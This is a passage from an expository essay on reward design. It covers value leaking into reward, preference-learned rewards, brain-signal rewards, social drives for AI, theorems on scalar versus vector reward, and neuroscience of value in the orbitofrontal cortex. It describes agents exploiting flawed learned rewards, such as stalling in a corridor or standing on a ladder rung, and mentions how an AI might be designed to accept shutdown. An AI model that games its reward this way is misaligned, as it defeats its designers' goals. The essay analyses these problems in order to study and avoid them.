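The agent moves among three states, pictured here as rooms. It earns 0 on each step in a waiting room, −1 in a corridor and a large reward M in a treasure room. When it tries to leave the waiting room, it reaches the corridor with a small probability ε and otherwise stays put. From the corridor it can move to the treasure room or stay. The treasure room always leads back to the waiting room. The agent aims to maximize its average reward per step.

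Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on takes 102 steps for an average circuit and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The corridor's reward is −1, but its value is about 97 higher than the waiting room's because the treasure comes next. If 5% of value leaks into the reward, the corridor's reward rises to about 3.9. An agent that settles there collects 3.9 on every step, while one that keeps going round averages about 1.0. Training therefore favours settling in the corridor, where the true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a leak of just over 2% is enough to make settling there the favoured behaviour.

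Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the treasure is large enough and the wait long enough. The theorem covers only the three-state world, but they expect the same kind of problem wherever the most rewarding situations are hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding situation is easy to stay in.

Designers can give an agent value instead of reward without intending to. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people judge only the reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues show that if people also consider where each clip is heading, the method recovers value instead of reward from single-step clips, even with unlimited data. Longer clips give a mixture of the two. In the three-state world with ε = 0.01, an agent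 trained on the single-step comparisons stays in the corridor if the treasure is worth more than about 1.01.

Something like this happened in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function rewarded it for being on the way, so it stood on the top rung indefinitely.

Rewarding a means can sometimes help by speeding up learning, as the thirst penalty did. Biologists give a similar explanation for why animals seem to want food and play for their own sake. A designer who copied our innate drives exactly would therefore copy many means to reproduction. A safer way to include value is to reward the change in value from one step to the next instead of its level. The agent then earns no bonus for standing still in the corridor, and its bonuses around a full circuit cancel out if we ignore discounting.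 Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding rewards of this form doesn't change the best policy.

### Rewarding a model with brain signals

In January 2026, Maël Donoso of the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies proposed training AI models on recordings of human brains. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a standard method in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and those predictions serve as the reward. Donoso would add a signal from the raters' brains. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training would then maximise the average of

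r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − (a penalty for drifting from the original model),

where *r* is the predicted rating, B is a single number derived from activity in the vmPFC, the OFC or the ventral striatum (a deeper region associated with predicting reward), and α sets its weight. Since nobody can scan a rater for every answer, another model could predict B for new ones.

In support, Donoso cites evidence for the common-currency idea that the vmPFC values goods in the same way whatever their category. Donoso hopes brain activity may reveal things that ratings miss, such as a rater's confidence or effort, and some brain responses occur without the rater intending them. The paper is theoretical, and the brain signal would supplement the ratings, not replace them.

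Marklund and colleagues do not discuss brain recordings, so applying their result to this proposal is an inference. If B reflects what a rater expects to come of an answer, then raising α mixes more value into the reward. A rater might read the start of a clever plan for repairing a program and feel that a solution is close. A model that earns reward for that feeling could learn to write promising starts. The danger is small if the model gives one complete answer and the exchange ends, because there are no later steps at which it can keep earning that reward. It is greater for an agent that earns B at each of many steps.

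Ordinary ratings have the same weakness, so brain data would not introduce the problem. Brain data might reduce it if researchers could separate a rater's response to what has just happened from the anticipation of what comes next. Donoso suggests recording several regions at once, and some studies link OFC activity to the size of rewards already received. In theory, a prediction error would be a better target than a level of value, because it has the form that Ng and colleagues proved safe. But their proof assumes that each situation has a fixed value, while a rater's expectations change with experience. Marklund and colleagues also mention experiments by Knox and colleagues with a closely related quantity. It is harmless as a reward when exact, but it trained agents poorly when it was approximate.

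When the rating and the recording disagree, Bernheim's argument implies that the recording can't simply overrule the rating, because researchers identified the signal by its correlation with choices and reports. Hayden and Niv add that OFC activity changes when experimenters alter people's preferences by methods that should not change what an item is worth to them, so a strong signal could reflect attention or familiarity. Until researchers can distinguish these from value, there is little reason to give B much weight.

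### Choosing among social drives

Direct study of innate drives avoids confusing reward with value, but designers must still decide which drives to use. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, by Byrnes, describes four that shape how people treat one another. Sympathy makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval, the drive behind Byrnes's worry about unequal power, is the same reaction when the friend is thinking about you. The other two apply to enemies and reverse these reactions. Schadenfreude makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and provocation makes it rewarding to pick a fight.

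Byrnes would give an AI the drives for sympathy and approval and leave out those for schadenfreude and provocation. His account of the circuits behind these drives is a hypothesis that he says needs more scrutiny, but even a complete map of the circuits would not justify his selection, because all four drives are equally natural. He leaves out the hostile ones because human instincts "leave something to be desired", which is an ethical judgement that most people would share.

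Other choices are more contentious, such as whether an AI should care about animals directly. The innate detectors that direct our sympathy towards people also respond to charismatic animals. Byrnes leans towards tuning an AI to care specifically about people, so that animals benefit to the extent that people want them to. Someone with a different view of animals could accept all of his neuroscience but want a different reward function. Designers would also have to choose whose approval the AI seeks. Byrnes thinks software that recognises particular people would make this easy, whereas parents have little control over whom their teenagers admire.

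Sympathy can also be unsafe. An AI with a strong sympathy reward and nothing to balance it would want people to feel pleasure, and might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes relies on the effects of approval to prevent this. He argues that there should be some range of strengths at which sympathy matters without overriding everything else, but admits that nobody knows what that range is.

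Byrnes argues that designers who have chosen an AI's traits on ethical grounds still have reason to study the brain, because deciding to build sympathy doesn't tell them what code to write. The AI would need concepts of human emotions that its programmers can locate. It would have to use those concepts when it thinks about people, and those thoughts would have to trigger the reward. A detailed working model of human emotions would help with all of this, but he doesn't know how to get one soon. His argument is most convincing for the brain-like agents he has in mind. Language models already pick up many human concepts from text, as Carlsmith observes, so their designers may have another way to get the traits they want.

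A designer who knew the mechanism would also know which drives can be chosen separately. Byrnes thinks the same circuits produce both sympathy and the desire for approval in different everyday situations, so a designer could not get compassion without a desire for admiration by copying them. The hostile drives probably depend on a different group of cells in the hypothalamus and look easier to remove. An innate setting marks each person as a friend or an enemy, and a programmer could fix it at "friend". Byrnes thinks such an AI could still resist bullies out of sympathy for their victims. The harder problem is that sympathy seems to work by briefly simulating what another person feels, and leaving out a major emotion might disrupt the simulation. He concedes that an AI might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

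## What mathematics settles about scalar reward

A designer who has chosen an agent's drives must still decide whether to combine them into one number. Some goals can't be expressed that way. Bowling and colleagues listed five conditions on a set of preferences and proved that a scalar reward of the usual kind can express the preferences if and only if all five hold.

### Preferences among histories

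In their proof, a history is a record of everything an agent observed and did, such as "saw water, drank, saw food, ate". Chance affects both the world and the agent's behaviour, so the preferences rank lotteries over histories, meaning sets of possible histories with a probability for each. This ranking is the goal. It doesn't depend on the environment, which only limits the lotteries an agent can bring about.

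Ranking policies requires a further rule, because a policy may run forever. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better than another if, from some step onwards, the lottery it has produced so far is always preferred to the other's. A policy that spends its first fifty steps digging a well can therefore still rank higher. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this rule natural but only one of several possible, so the result depends on accepting it. They also compare reward to notation, because the numbers have meaning only through the preferences they reproduce. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

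### Five conditions and a theorem

The first four conditions, or axioms, come from the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern on game theory in the 1940s.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Having no view at all is ruled out.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. If you prefer tea to coffee, you also prefer a 30% chance of tea and a 70% chance of juice to a 30% chance of coffee and a 70% chance of juice.
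- Continuity: if coffee ranks between tea and juice, then at some odds a gamble between tea and juice is exactly as good as coffee. No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

Together these guarantee a utility *u*, a number for each history, such that the better lottery always has the higher average utility. This is enough to define a scalar reward, because the designer can reward the agent after each step with the change in the utility of its history so far. But that reward may depend on everything since the beginning, so computing it may require a record of the whole history.

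The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Adding a step *t* to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on *t*. Suppose a coin toss will send a traveller to Rome or to Oslo, and one of the trips has to begin with an hour's wait. If the factor for waiting is 1, the traveller doesn't mind which trip begins with the wait, however much they prefer Rome.

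The Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there are a reward *r* and a discount γ, each depending only on the latest step, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the step *t* followed by the history *h*. (A Markov reward is one that needs no memory of earlier steps.) The main part of the proof is short. Compare *h* with the empty history, in which nothing happens and whose utility we can set at 0. Without the extra step, the gap between them is u(h). With it, the gap is u(t·h) − u(t). By the fifth condition the second gap is γ(t) times the first, and if we call u(t) the reward r(t), the formula follows.

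Applying the formula repeatedly gives the usual discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount can differ between kinds of steps. The discount is part of the goal, so a designer who sets it to 0.9 to make training easier may be changing the agent's goal.

### Goals that need a memory

Many supposed counterexamples to scalar reward break only the fifth condition. Suppose a robot keeps moving back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and its owner wants it to play music in exactly one of the rooms but doesn't care which. Let the reward depend only on the current room and on whether the robot plays music there. If playing only in the kitchen and playing only in the hall are both optimal, then playing must earn the same reward as silence in each room. Playing in both rooms, or in neither, is then also optimal.

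Under the fifth condition, an extra step may shrink a preference but not reverse it. The condition fails here because music in the hall reverses what the owner wants in the kitchen. A scalar reward with a little memory solves the problem by giving the robot a reward of 1 whenever it does the opposite of what it did in the last room. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and others, gives examples of this kind and attributes all its negative results to the ban on memory.

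*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the same puzzle with a vector of two rewards. One counts the steps with music, the other counts them negatively, and the robot must reach a minimum on each. With a discount of 0.9, constant music scores 10 and constant silence 0, so requiring a score between 2 and 8 excludes both and allows music in one room. More generally, Miura proves that a single score with a single minimum can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones only if no mixture of acceptable policies behaves, on average, like a mixture of unacceptable ones. For a vector, the condition is only that no single unacceptable policy behaves, on average, like a mixture of acceptable ones. A vector can therefore separate any set of deterministic policies from all other deterministic policies, provided that no policy in the set visits the same situations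 and takes the same actions there as one outside it.

So without memory, vector reward can express more than scalar reward, but it isn't always the better tool. A robot that tosses a coin in each room to decide whether to play music would also score about 5 and pass, although the owner never asked for music at random. The scalar reward with memory would give that robot only half the reward it gives a robot that follows the instructions.

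Combining goals with different time horizons also requires memory. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which a day of play is worth 0.5 with a daily discount of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. Adding the two totals gives 3.00 for working every day, 3.20 for playing today and working from then on, and 3.18 for playing for two days first. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work tomorrow. But the sums are the same tomorrow, so it plays every day, which is worth only 1.00. Pitis proves that no memoryless reward can consistently combine goals whose discounts may differ in this way, and shows that adding one parameter for each goal fixes the problem.

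### The agent's goals and the designer's

The memory may belong to the designer. Bowling and colleagues treat two cases. With subjective goals, the agent can calculate the reward from its own observations. With objective goals, the preferences belong to a designer, who watches a separate stream of events and sends the agent a reward. The designer may see more than the agent. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot may notice that it has cracked a vase behind it and remember that it cracked another last week.

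The theorem holds in both cases, but in the second, the designer's observations replace the agent's. The five conditions then apply to the designer's preferences about what happens, and the agent doesn't need to have had any preferences before training.

### A weighted sum that fails and a scalar that works

Suppose an agent can bring a stranded traveller one of three loads: 10 units of food and no water, 4 units of each, or 10 units of water and no food. The traveller needs the middle load. A weighted sum with weight *w* on food and 1 − *w* on water scores the loads 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*). Either the first or the last score is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the middle load. A reward equal to the smaller of the two amounts is also a single number, but it scores the loads 0, 4 and 0 and so selects the right one.

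*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) responds to the claim that maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce every kind of intelligence. One of its arguments is that weighted sums miss good compromises in concave stretches of the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve unless another gets worse. The load (4, 4) is such a compromise. If it had 6 units of each instead, equal weights would choose it. The argument holds against weighted sums but does not apply to other ways of combining objectives into a scalar.

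The difficulty also arises in practice, where an agent may not easily learn a goal even if a scalar can express it. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) trained agents on tasks that include a simulated submarine, which can collect more valuable treasure by travelling farther. For the submarine, they tried eleven settings of the weights, trained for 400,000 steps on each, and averaged the results over ten trials. Performance depended heavily on the shape of the front, and the formulas favoured some parts of it. A non-linear formula also had trouble, and agents often lost good solutions they had found earlier in training.

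The smaller-amount reward works only if the designer applies it to each load before averaging. A coin toss between all food and all water brings an average of 5 units of each, and the smaller of those averages is 5, which is more than 4. But every actual trip leaves the traveller without food or without water. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains when it makes sense to average first and when to apply the formula first. A company that processes many videos a day can reasonably judge its system by average speed and power use, but a patient who will have a treatment once cares about that one result. A designer could also apply the formula at every step, but then an agent that picks up food on one step and water on the next would get no reward for either.

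Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that when a goal ranks policies by their average totals, a memoryless scalar reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum. Such a reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the smaller of two averages, unless one of the averages is never above the other. The result does not apply to the scalar in the traveller's case, because that scalar scores each delivery separately and the agent or the designer has to keep a running total of the load. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops methods for agents that keep such a total. Abel and Ho point out that this allows goals such as keeping the total within a certain range.

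### A limit on average risk

A scalar reward cannot express some goals, even for an agent with perfect memory. For example, a designer might want a foraging agent to gather as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of injury at or below 10%.

| Plan | Average food | Risk of injury | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 20% | No |
| Cautious | 4 | 10% | Yes |
| Resting | 0 | 0% | Yes |
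| Bold or resting, by coin toss | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| Cautious or resting, by coin toss | 2 | 5% | Yes |

The cautious plan beats the bold plan because the bold plan breaks the limit. When each is mixed evenly with resting, both mixes are within the limit, and the bold mix is better because it yields 5 units of food against 2. This reversal violates independence, since both plans were mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. No utility can reproduce these preferences, because if u(cautious) is greater than u(bold), adding u(resting) to both and halving the results leaves the cautious mix ahead. The argument covers every scalar reward that an agent maximises on average, however complicated. Bowling and colleagues give a similar counterexample.

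Continuity also fails. It requires some gamble between cautious and bold to be exactly as good as resting, because resting ranks between them. But any chance of bold pushes the average risk above 10% and makes the gamble unacceptable.

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each injury. If the penalty is below 50 units of food, the agent's best plan is to be bold every day. If it is above 50, the best plan is to rest every day. At exactly 50, both plans and any mixture of them score 0, so the agent has no reason to choose the 50–50 mixture the designer wants over being bold every day. The cautious plan is never the best. In general, a goal that limits an average may require an agent to randomise, whereas a scalar reward always has at least one best policy that doesn't.

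These results are about expressing the whole ranking of policies. If the designer only wants the agent to be cautious in this one world, a reward of 1 for each cautious trip and 0 for anything else is enough. Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current situation, some reward makes it optimal. They ask for the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex world, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. A reward for cautious trips would also become useless if the food moved to a safer place.

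The designer might also reconsider the goal. The agent still runs a 20% risk on days when the coin comes up "bold", and someone worried about those days may really want to forbid bold trips. A scalar reward can come close to forbidding them. If each bold trip incurs a penalty of 100, the bold plan scores −90 and the coin toss between bold and resting scores −45, so both rank below the cautious plan. A scalar can express this new goal because it penalizes each trip instead of limiting an average.

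### Priorities that nothing can outweigh

A lexicographic ordering ranks options as a dictionary orders words. The first objective decides, and the second matters only if there is a tie. Vamplew and colleagues cite such orderings as goals that no scalar can represent. The difficulty comes from uncertainty. Suppose safety is the first objective and food, which never exceeds 10 units, is the second. Without uncertainty, a reward of 1,000 for safety plus the amount of food would always put safety first. With uncertainty, reducing the chance of disaster by 0.001 adds only 1 to the expected reward, so 10 units of food outweigh it. Raising the 1,000 would shrink the risk tolerated for food but not eliminate it.

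Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that dropping continuity while keeping the other three classical conditions turns utilities into vectors, which people compare lexicographically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to agents that act over many steps. It adds a condition called Safety First, under which any chance of a particular catastrophe makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The designer then needs exactly two numbers, one for the probability of staying safe and one for the ordinary reward.

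These agents are easier to handle than agents with a limit on average risk. Because their preferences still satisfy independence, they always have a policy that involves no coin tosses and is best from every starting point, just as with scalar reward. But avoiding catastrophe always comes first. If injury counted as the catastrophe, the forager would rest forever, since even the cautious plan carries some risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such goals suit only cases in which the designer refuses every trade-off, and that these may be less common in practice.

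Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, think shutting down on command is one of these cases. They would rank the command above every task, because a valuable enough task can outweigh any finite reward for obeying. They would also give up completeness when an AI learns from people's choices. A person choosing between two answers they cannot compare may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and an AI that assumes complete preferences will treat the change as irrational. On this view, a designer may have good reason to want preferences that violate the conditions.

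Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vector rewards help an agent adapt when priorities change. An agent that receives only the sum of its food and water rewards can't tell how much of each it earned, so if its owner later decides that water matters twice as much, it has to learn again. An agent that receives both numbers can learn policies for several sets of weights in advance and switch almost immediately. The vector speeds up learning, but a scalar can still express either the old weighting or the new one. Vamplew and colleagues add that a scalar is a vector with one component, so methods for vectors are more general. The theorem gives the conditions under which a single number can replace the extra rule that a longer vector needs for settling trade-offs.

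### Do living things break the conditions?

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, apply the five conditions to organisms. They concede that a scalar reward can represent many drives. A fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst, and if the weights change with circumstances, those circumstances can be treated as part of the agent's situation. Their objections concern two other features of biological goals.

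The first argument is that evolution produces forms of life that nobody can rank. Grass and grasshoppers survive in different ways, and neither is the better solution. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that the ultimate goal of living things, to persist and replicate, violates completeness. But completeness applies to the preferences of someone who has a goal. Even if evolution doesn't rank grass and grasshoppers, a grasshopper or the designer of a robot could still rank the histories that matter to them.

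Their second objection is that drives such as keeping warm act as limits rather than quantities to maximise. They describe an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget", and argue that this violates independence, as in the foraging example. They are right if the budget limits an average, but many bodily limits don't have this form. An animal dies when its own temperature goes too high, whatever the average is, and a scalar that penalises death heavily can represent such a limit without violating any of the conditions. Whether animals have goals that do violate the conditions is a question for biology. Even if they do, a designer need not want the same kind of goals.

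### Chance and choice

A theorem from July 2026 changes how broadly independence must hold. Many learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for varying its choices. If three actions are each worth 1, a standard version of the bonus can make the choice among them worth about 2.1, while a lottery that picks one of the three at random is worth only 1. This violates independence, because the agent's own random choice should be worth no more than the average of its results.

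*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment and using separate conditions for the agent's choices. One of these conditions is that the relative odds of choosing two actions must not depend on which other actions are available. Pitis proves that, with some further assumptions, these conditions permit exactly one form of bonus, up to a constant that sets its size. Designers who use this bonus treat the agent's ability to choose as valuable in itself, and Pitis regards this as their decision.

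A limit on average risk violates even this narrower form of independence. Suppose storms keep the forager at home on half of all days. The mixing is then pure chance, yet the bold plan still comes to rank above the cautious one.

### What the designer has to know

Whether a scalar is enough therefore depends on what the designer prefers, and the proof uses no brain measurements. Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the classical conditions. Bowling and colleagues argue that this is not evidence against scalar reward, because expressing a goal is different from pursuing one. Someone whose choices at lunch are inconsistent can still write a consistent goal for a delivery robot. Brain research could matter indirectly if it helped to reveal what the people an agent serves want, for instance whether they find two outcomes equally good or cannot compare them. Designers can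 also ask a client directly whether a limit applies to each trip or to the average, and whether any amount of food would justify one more injury in a million trips.

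## Experiments on value in the brain

Those theorems don't explain how a brain compares an apple with an orange. To find out, neuroscientists record from single neurons, scan people as they choose, and silence or stimulate particular regions. Recordings and scans can show that activity rises and falls with value, but only silencing or stimulating a region can show that choices depend on its activity.

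### Monkeys and juice

Much of the single-neuron evidence comes from tasks in which monkeys choose between two juices offered in varying amounts. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded from the OFC during such choices. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice about as often as three of apple, the experimenters can express the value of every offer in drops of apple juice and look for neurons whose firing varies with that value.

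They found such neurons, and their firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. However, the neurons that track offers each respond to only one juice. An "apple" neuron fires more as the amount of apple juice grows, regardless of the amount of grape juice. The neurons that track the value of the chosen juice are better evidence of a shared scale, because they should respond alike to one drop of grape and three of apple. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) defend this interpretation in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, noting that these variables explained the activity better than many alternatives, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them.

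Juice is only one of the things an animal might want. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also describe an experiment by Watson and Platt in which male macaques gave up some of their juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters. OFC activity matched the rate at which the animals traded juice for pictures.

A scale should also stay the same when the alternatives change, but Hayden and Niv argue that the brain's signals often don't. Their first example is a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz. The monkeys liked raisins best, then apple, then cereal, and only two of the foods were available in each block of trials. One neuron became active before the apple arrived if the other food in the block was cereal, but not if it was raisins. Of 65 neurons that distinguished between rewards, the responses of 40 depended on the pairing. Hayden and Niv think the simplest explanation is that these neurons signal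 a preference. A preference is the result of a comparison, so the brain can't also use the signal to make that comparison.

Defenders of value coding explain the same result by range adaptation. A neuron has a maximum firing rate, so its response to each unit of value depends on the range of values on offer. If a neuron can fire up to 20 times a second and offers are worth between 0 and 4 units, each unit can add 5 spikes a second. If offers are worth up to 10 units, each can add only 2. The same piece of apple then produces different responses in different blocks, even though the neuron encodes an amount rather than a rank.

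Full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials, so experimenters can test this explanation by changing the pairing from trial to trial. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) did this with three juices. Neurons that followed the value of one juice responded to it the same way whichever juice was the alternative.

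*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing a juice's range did not change preferences, and concludes that the decision circuit corrects for range adaptation. Without that correction, a juice would seem better whenever its range was narrow, because each unit of value would produce more spikes. If the conclusion is right, a given firing rate in one of these neurons does not correspond to a fixed value, and the common scale exists only for a circuit that adjusts for the range.

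### One circle or two bars

The latest recordings from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory extend the task to three options. Barretto-Garcia, Tu and Padoa-Schioppa (2026), in *Neuronal Activity in Orbitofrontal Cortex during Trinary Choices under Risk*, offered monkeys juices that differed in flavour, quantity and the probability of arriving. In an earlier conference paper, *Neuronal activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between three options* (2024), they reported on 1,466 neurons from two monkeys, recorded over about 250 sessions of 500 to 600 trials each. They defined the value of an offer as

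V = ρ × p^γ × q,

where *q* is the quantity, *p* is the probability, ρ is how much the animal likes the flavour, and γ describes its attitude to risk. With γ = 0.7, an even chance of 4 drops is worth about 2.5 certain drops, although it yields only 2 on average. An animal with that γ likes to gamble, as these monkeys generally did.

OFC activity followed V more closely than it followed the average quantity of juice, and it varied across sessions with the animals' attitudes. The neurons represented the offers the same way regardless of menu size, and adding an option did not change the monkeys' relative preference between the others. These results, published five years after Hayden and Niv's critique, directly address the charge that OFC signals are merely relative, although all the rewards were still juice.

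Perkins and Rich (2025) presented the options differently and came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same region in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*. They showed each option to two monkeys as a pair of coloured bars, one for the sweetness of a drink and one for the probability of getting it. For some colours a taller bar was better, and for others a shorter bar was better. If a monkey first combines an option's two bars into a value, it should make more mistakes when those two bars follow different rules. If it instead compares sweetness with sweetness, it should make more mistakes when the two sweetness bars follow different rules. Accuracy fell only in the second case, and the monkeys' eyes moved most often between bars of the same kind.

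The recordings fitted this behaviour. At any moment, only about 10% of the 322 OFC neurons tracked both qualities of the chosen option, while 20–30% tracked a single quality. When a monkey looked at a bar, the neurons tended to fire more if the quality it showed was high and less if the same quality was high in the other option. This pattern reversed when the monkey looked across to the other option's bar. Perkins and Rich used simulated neurons to check that the pattern wasn't a by-product of the animals' habit of looking at better options first.

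Differences in how the offers were displayed may explain much of the disagreement. Barretto-Garcia and colleagues drew each offer as a single partly filled circle, with the radius showing quantity and the filled angle showing probability. A single shape may encourage a monkey to judge the offer as a whole, whereas separate bars encourage it to compare offers on one attribute at a time.

The choices themselves could not have distinguished the two accounts. Suppose a monkey gives sweetness *s* a weight *a* and probability *p* a weight *b*. Then

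a(s₁ − s₂) + b(p₁ − p₂) = (as₁ + bp₁) − (as₂ + bp₂).

The left side compares the options one quality at a time, the right side compares their total values, and both always give the same winner. Perkins and Rich found that an additive formula like this fitted their monkeys' choices better than a multiplicative one. An animal that compares quality by quality still needs the weights as an exchange rate between sweetness and probability. But it never needs to compute the single number for each option that the common-currency hypothesis is about.

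### Does the signal add up?

If neurons measure value on a scale, their responses to combinations of goods should be predictable. Hayden and Niv develop this test from an experiment by Rich and Wallis (2016), *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*. Monkeys chose between pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice or, in other blocks, for four levels of a different reward. Rich and Wallis trained a classifier, a program that sorts patterns into categories, to tell from OFC activity which level was on offer, and it did better than chance. During a single choice, the activity alternated between patterns associated with the two options, as though the animal were considering each in turn.

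Hayden and Niv reply that the classifier may have been distinguishing four different things, as it might distinguish four faces, without any scale connecting them. They propose showing an animal two offers of 0.05 ml together. If the neurons encode value, their response should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.10 ml. The combination should be new to the animal, so that it can't have memorised the answer. As far as Hayden and Niv knew in 2021, nobody had run this test.

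If an experiment uses only one juice, neurons that measure volume would also pass a test of common currency. The test needs combinations of different goods, and bundle experiments like those Pastor-Bernier and colleagues ran on satiety come closer to that. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (2019) examined bundles that monkeys liked equally, such as a lot of one reward with a little of another, or the reverse. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, on Wolfram Schultz's website, describes similar responses to equally preferred bundles with different amounts of juice, and takes this as evidence that neurons integrate the parts into one value. But almost a third of the neurons sensitive to more than one reward didn't fit this pattern, because they also distinguished between bundles the animal liked equally.

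### Scanning people

Studies of people cover a wider range of goods. *The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher, 2012) pooled 13 functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) studies, which measure neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. It found that activity in one part of the vmPFC and the adjoining OFC tracked subjective value across different types of reward.

Overlap in a scan doesn't establish a common scale, because the smallest unit of a scan, a voxel, contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. One group of neurons for food and another for money could both lie inside it. In *Category-dependent and category-independent goal-value codes in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty (2013) therefore analysed patterns across many voxels. If food and consumer goods share a code, a classifier that has learned to recognise valuable food from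 these patterns should also recognise valuable consumer goods. They found a shared code of this kind in the medial prefrontal cortex and, lower down in the medial OFC, separate areas with one code for the value of food and another for the value of consumer goods.

Results from any one scanning study depend heavily on the analysis. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people who were accepting or refusing gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, several of them about the vmPFC, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way. The participants formed two groups that saw different ranges of gambles. In the first group, 37% of the teams found that vmPFC activity rose with the possible gain, and 84% found that it fell with the possible loss. In the second group, only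 21% found the rise with possible gain. Combining the teams' statistical maps revealed more agreement than their yes-or-no answers did. That is a reason to trust pooled evidence such as Levy and Glimcher's more than a single study, although pooling can't remove a confound that all the studies share.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that brain scans often show value signals closer to the midline than recordings in monkeys do, and that the two areas have largely different connections. Activity near the midline could partly reflect the body's reactions to reward, such as a change in heart rate, rather than value. Distortion in the scanner may also hide signals from the central OFC.

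A more recent study suggests that the OFC represents what a reward is as well as how good it is. Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, scanned 30 hungry people who had learned that certain symbols predicted one of two food smells, such as orange or popcorn. Each person found the two smells about equally pleasant. In each round of a game, they saw two of the symbols and then chose between planets that offered one smell or the other. When both symbols predicted orange, people chose an orange planet more often than chance. When the symbols predicted different smells, the pattern of activity in the lateral OFC tended to show which smell the person would choose.

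*Wanting this, not that* (Charbonneau and Rich, 2026), a commentary on the study, argues that standard value-based accounts predict an even split between equally pleasant options. A defender of the common scale could answer that the symbol briefly raises the value of the smell associated with it, as passing a pizzeria makes pizza more attractive. The link between brain activity and choice was also somewhat fragile. It was clear in the original analysis (p = 0.009) but marginal (p = 0.054) when the researchers defined each person's brain region from the other participants' data. When they controlled for the symbols' appearance, the link held up under both definitions of the region.

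### Silencing and stimulating

Damage to the OFC changes some choices but not others. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, patients with OFC damage were more likely than healthy people to have circular preferences among foods, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Monkeys normally switch to another food after eating their fill of one. Damage to the central OFC greatly weakens this tendency but leaves basic food preferences intact. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take this as a sign that the region has a specific function. It also means a monkey can prefer one food to another without the region that supposedly computes their values.

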